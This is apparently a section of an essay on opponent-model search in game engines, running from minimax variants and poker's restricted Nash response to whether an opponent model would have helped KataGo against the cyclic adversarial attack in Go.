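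Opponent-model search takes more computation than minimax. In the example, once minimax finds that R allows a reply worth 2, it can ignore the other reply, because L already guarantees 4. Opponent-model search has to examine both replies to find out which the opponent prefers. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) shows that M* generally can't skip branches this way, but can if the two players' evaluations satisfy certain conditions. Programs of that era got much of their depth from skipping branches, so using a model of the opponent could reduce how far ahead the engine searched.

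Carmel and Markovitch also proposed a cautious version for models with a known limit on their error. If the model's estimate of the opponent's rating could be off by up to ε, the search considers every rating within ε of that estimate. As ε grows, the method becomes minimax.

### What the early tests found

An exact model of the opponent can turn a lost game into a win. In an example from Donkers, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player should win by taking one and leaving four. But suppose the second player knows the first never takes three. The second player then takes one, leaving three. The first player has to leave one or two, and the second player takes them all. The second player would have lost to perfect play anyway, so relying on the model risked nothing.

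The gains in larger games were modest. In a 2001 othello experiment, the engine searched deeper than its opponent, used the same evaluation function and was given the opponent's exact search depth. According to Donkers, using this information improved on minimax by at most 4 per cent, and the experimenters didn't show that the difference was statistically significant.

Carmel and Markovitch tested their method on draughts. A correct model of the opponent helped, especially when the opponent searched less or had a worse evaluation function, but an incorrect model could do harm. Donkers notes that the evaluation function in these tests subtracted 0.004 points for every piece on the board, so an exchange of two pieces raised both players' scores by 0.008. Minimax treats whatever raises the engine's score as bad for the opponent, so it predicted that the opponent would avoid exchanges that the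 opponent's own evaluation favoured. Two programs can mispredict each other in this way even when they have the same evaluation function.

Carmel and Markovitch also learned models from an opponent's past moves. A few examples were enough to predict a fixed opponent almost perfectly, but the learner had to know in advance every feature of the position that the opponent's evaluation might use. There is no such list of the features a person uses to judge a Go position.

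Donkers studied these methods in his thesis and concluded that their applicability was "clearly less than expected previously". As of 2003, no tournament program used opponent-model search. Programmers adapted to particular rivals by hand, for example by preparing openings that led to positions a rival had played badly.

### BRExIt

Hernandez and colleagues built BRExIt by adding an opponent model to expert iteration, the training loop used in AlphaZero. The engine trains against a fixed opponent instead of a copy of itself, and an extra output of its network learns to predict that opponent's moves. During training, the search uses these predictions as priors on the opponent's turns and the engine's own policy as priors on its own turns. If the opponent's actual policy network is available, the search can use that instead.

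The value network changes too, because it learns from games against the fixed opponent σ. It therefore estimates V(π, σ), the engine's result against that opponent, instead of V(π, π), its result against a copy of itself.

Hernandez and colleagues tested BRExIt on Connect Four. They made two opponents by freezing a self-play program after 200,000 and 600,000 games, and a third that picked one of the two at random for each game. They trained each version of the engine ten times against each opponent, for 48 hours per run, and then measured how often its network won without search.

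A run that used the opponent's real policy in the search had more than a 97 per cent chance of ending with a higher win rate than a run of ordinary expert iteration. The chance was about 90 per cent when the search used the learned model instead. These percentages do not measure how much higher the win rate was.

The model helped only when the search used it. When the network learned to predict the opponent's moves but the search did not use the predictions, the engine usually did worse than with no model. This is surprising, since Wu found that a similar output sped up KataGo's training even though KataGo never uses it in play. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the effects differ because their output predicts the opponent's move in the current position, while KataGo's predicts the reply one turn later.

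Predicting the opponent's moves more accurately didn't clearly make the engine stronger. A model trained on the opponent's full move probabilities was more accurate than one trained only on the moves the opponent chose, but in most comparisons the engine played no better with it.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to Go, partly because the opponents were weak. A basic tree search with random playouts needed fewer than 100 passes per move to beat either frozen program 80 per cent of the time. (The program frozen earlier was harder for this search to beat, although it lost to the later one in direct games.) Hernandez and colleagues also measured each network only against the opponent it had trained on, so the results don't show whether the network had become easier for other opponents to beat.

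### Models of a weaker player

An engine often doesn't know its opponent's policy but has some idea of the opponent's strength. Donkers describes a method from 1983, by Andrew Reibman and Bruce Ballard, in which the opponent chooses the r-th best move with a probability proportional to

(1 − P)^(r−1).

With P = 0.8 and three legal moves, the opponent plays the best one about 81 per cent of the time, the second best 16 per cent and the worst 3 per cent. Donkers objects that the formula does not account for the position's difficulty. The refutation of a trap ranks first whether a beginner would see it at once or finding it takes ten moves of calculation.

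ALBATROSS, which Yannik Mahlau and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines this approach with AlphaZero's. It replaces the ranks with values, so the probability of a move a is proportional to

exp(λ Q(a)),

where Q(a) is how good the move is for the player making it and λ measures how rational that player is. At λ = 0, the player moves at random. If two moves differ in value by 0.4 and λ is 5, the player chooses the better one about 88 per cent of the time. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones.

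ALBATROSS first trains a network to imitate players at many levels of λ, with λ as an input. It then trains a second network to respond to them. During a game, it estimates λ from the opponent's moves so far and gives the estimate to the second network. KataGo's playout advantage also describes an opponent by a single number, but KataGo takes it from the handicap or the user's settings. Mahlau and colleagues designed ALBATROSS for games in which players move at the same time. In Battlesnake, where snakes compete on a grid, ALBATROSS exploited weak opponents in a way that AlphaZero did not.

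In Pommerman, four players lay bombs in a maze and all move at once, so a search over every combination of moves quickly becomes too large. In 2023, Jannis Weil and colleagues used models, based on hand-written rules or learned through self-play, to choose the moves of some or all of the other players. If models control all three, the engine can search as though it were playing alone. If they control two, it can search against the third as in an ordinary two-player game. Opponent models also save computation here, which matters much less in Go, where there is one opponent and the players take turns.

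### Adapting without a model

An engine can also adjust to a weaker player without predicting any particular mistake. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) describes a search designed to keep the game close. Like minimax, it assumes the opponent will play the strongest reply. On its own turn, it chooses the move with the smallest non-negative value, or the highest value if all are negative. When the opponent makes a mistake, the engine chooses a move that gives back most of the advantage it gained.

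Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested this on seven board games, including chess and Chinese chess but not Go. They matched engines that used 20 strong evaluation networks against engines that used 20 weak ones. With 20 seconds per move, the strong side won 94.8 per cent of games with ordinary minimax. With Minibal, the strong side won 21.5 per cent, drew 54.1 per cent and lost 24.4 per cent.

An earlier version chose the value closest to zero, whether positive or negative. It lost 69 per cent of its games, perhaps because it kept choosing positions that were slightly lost. The later version still won considerably more often than it lost against a much weaker opponent. Nobody has tested it on people. More than half of its balanced results were draws, which are impossible in Go with a half-point komi.

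Minibal shows that an engine can respond to its opponent's strength while still assuming perfect replies, but the engine does this by giving up its advantage. To win more often, as White needs to do in a handicap game, an engine has to predict its opponent's likely mistakes.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

A player tuned to one opponent can lose badly to another, as a player who always chooses paper does against scissors. Poker researchers have studied how to get some of the benefit of tuning without all of the risk.

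One answer is the restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced in 2007. Let σ be the model of the opponent and p the engine's confidence in it. The engine chooses the strategy π that maximises

p U(π, σ) + (1 − p) × min over τ of U(π, τ).

The first part is the result if the opponent follows the model σ. The second is the result against the opponent τ that is worst for π. Setting p = 0 gives minimax play, and p = 1 gives a best response to the model. For p between 0 and 1, no other strategy with the same worst case does better against σ.

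The rock-lover from earlier plays rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each. If p is 0.7, the best strategy is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

| Strategy | Average result against the rock-lover | Worst average result |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper ⅔, rock ⅓ | +0.27 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.40 | −1 |

The compromise gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. Playing rock as well as paper limits the risk because rock beats scissors, which an opponent could play to exploit too much paper.

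Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm later studied a stricter form of safety for repeated games. Their player risks only what the opponent's earlier mistakes have given it, so on average it never does worse than the minimax value.

In a game of perfect information, an engine can sometimes use a model of its opponent without risk. If several moves have the same minimax value, it can choose the one this opponent is most likely to answer badly. Donkers describes a version by Peter Jansen, who chose among the best moves by counting the opponent's correct replies. If two moves lead to a draw under perfect play, but one leaves the opponent a single correct reply out of 20 and the other leaves 15, the engine plays the first. White's position at the start of most handicap games is an extreme case, because every move loses to perfect play.

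Johanson and colleagues' formula is hard to apply in Go because the engine doesn't know the minimax values. The second part of the formula requires the worst possible result, which KataGo can only estimate with its own networks and search. If those networks rate a doomed ring of stones as safe, the worst case looks like a win, and the formula permits the risks it is supposed to limit.

### Would a model have saved KataGo from the cyclic attack?

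KataGo can use some of its search visits to explore replies predicted by the network trained on human games. This is the closest a top Go engine comes to opponent-model search. There seem to be no published match results showing how much it helps against people, and no one appears to have given KataGo a model of the cyclic adversary and replayed the games KataGo lost to it.

The effect would probably depend on how close the capture was. Early in the game, a model would correctly predict the adversary's poor opening moves, but KataGo already evaluates those correctly. As the adversary begins to surround the ring, a correct prediction could hurt KataGo. Its value network rates the ring as safe, so the adversary's moves around it look like wasted turns. This is the L and R example with the engine's rating wrong. Predicting those moves in the search would raise KataGo's estimate of the position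 and give it more reason to leave the ring alone.

Near the end, the same model could help a great deal. In the games Pelrine examined, the last chance to save the ring came around six to eight moves before the capture, three or four of them by the adversary. If KataGo's policy network gives four such moves a prior of 1 per cent each, a search of 4,096 visits will almost certainly never follow all four. If a model gave each of them 50 per cent, about 256 visits would follow the whole sequence, assuming equal values and ignoring KataGo's own choices in between. The search would then reach positions where the stones are gone and the value network can detect the loss. KataGo would still have to find the move that saves the ring, and it might have only one turn left to play it.

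KataGo would also need a way to obtain the opponent model. A general estimate of the opponent's strength, like the one in ALBATROSS, could mislead it. The adversary plays like a novice for most of the game, so an engine that estimated its strength from those moves would predict that it will miss the capture too. A model trained on the adversary's own games would avoid this mistake. But anyone who has those games can also train KataGo's value network on them, which corrects its evaluation of the ring directly.

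Later adversaries changed the shape of the loop and how they attacked it, so a model of the first adversary might have predicted them poorly. One could test this by keeping KataGo's value network and replacing only its priors on the opponent's turns, first with the policy network of the adversary it is playing and then with that of an earlier one. If the first change prevented most of the losses and the second didn't, KataGo would need a new model for each attacker. If neither did, the value network would be the main cause.
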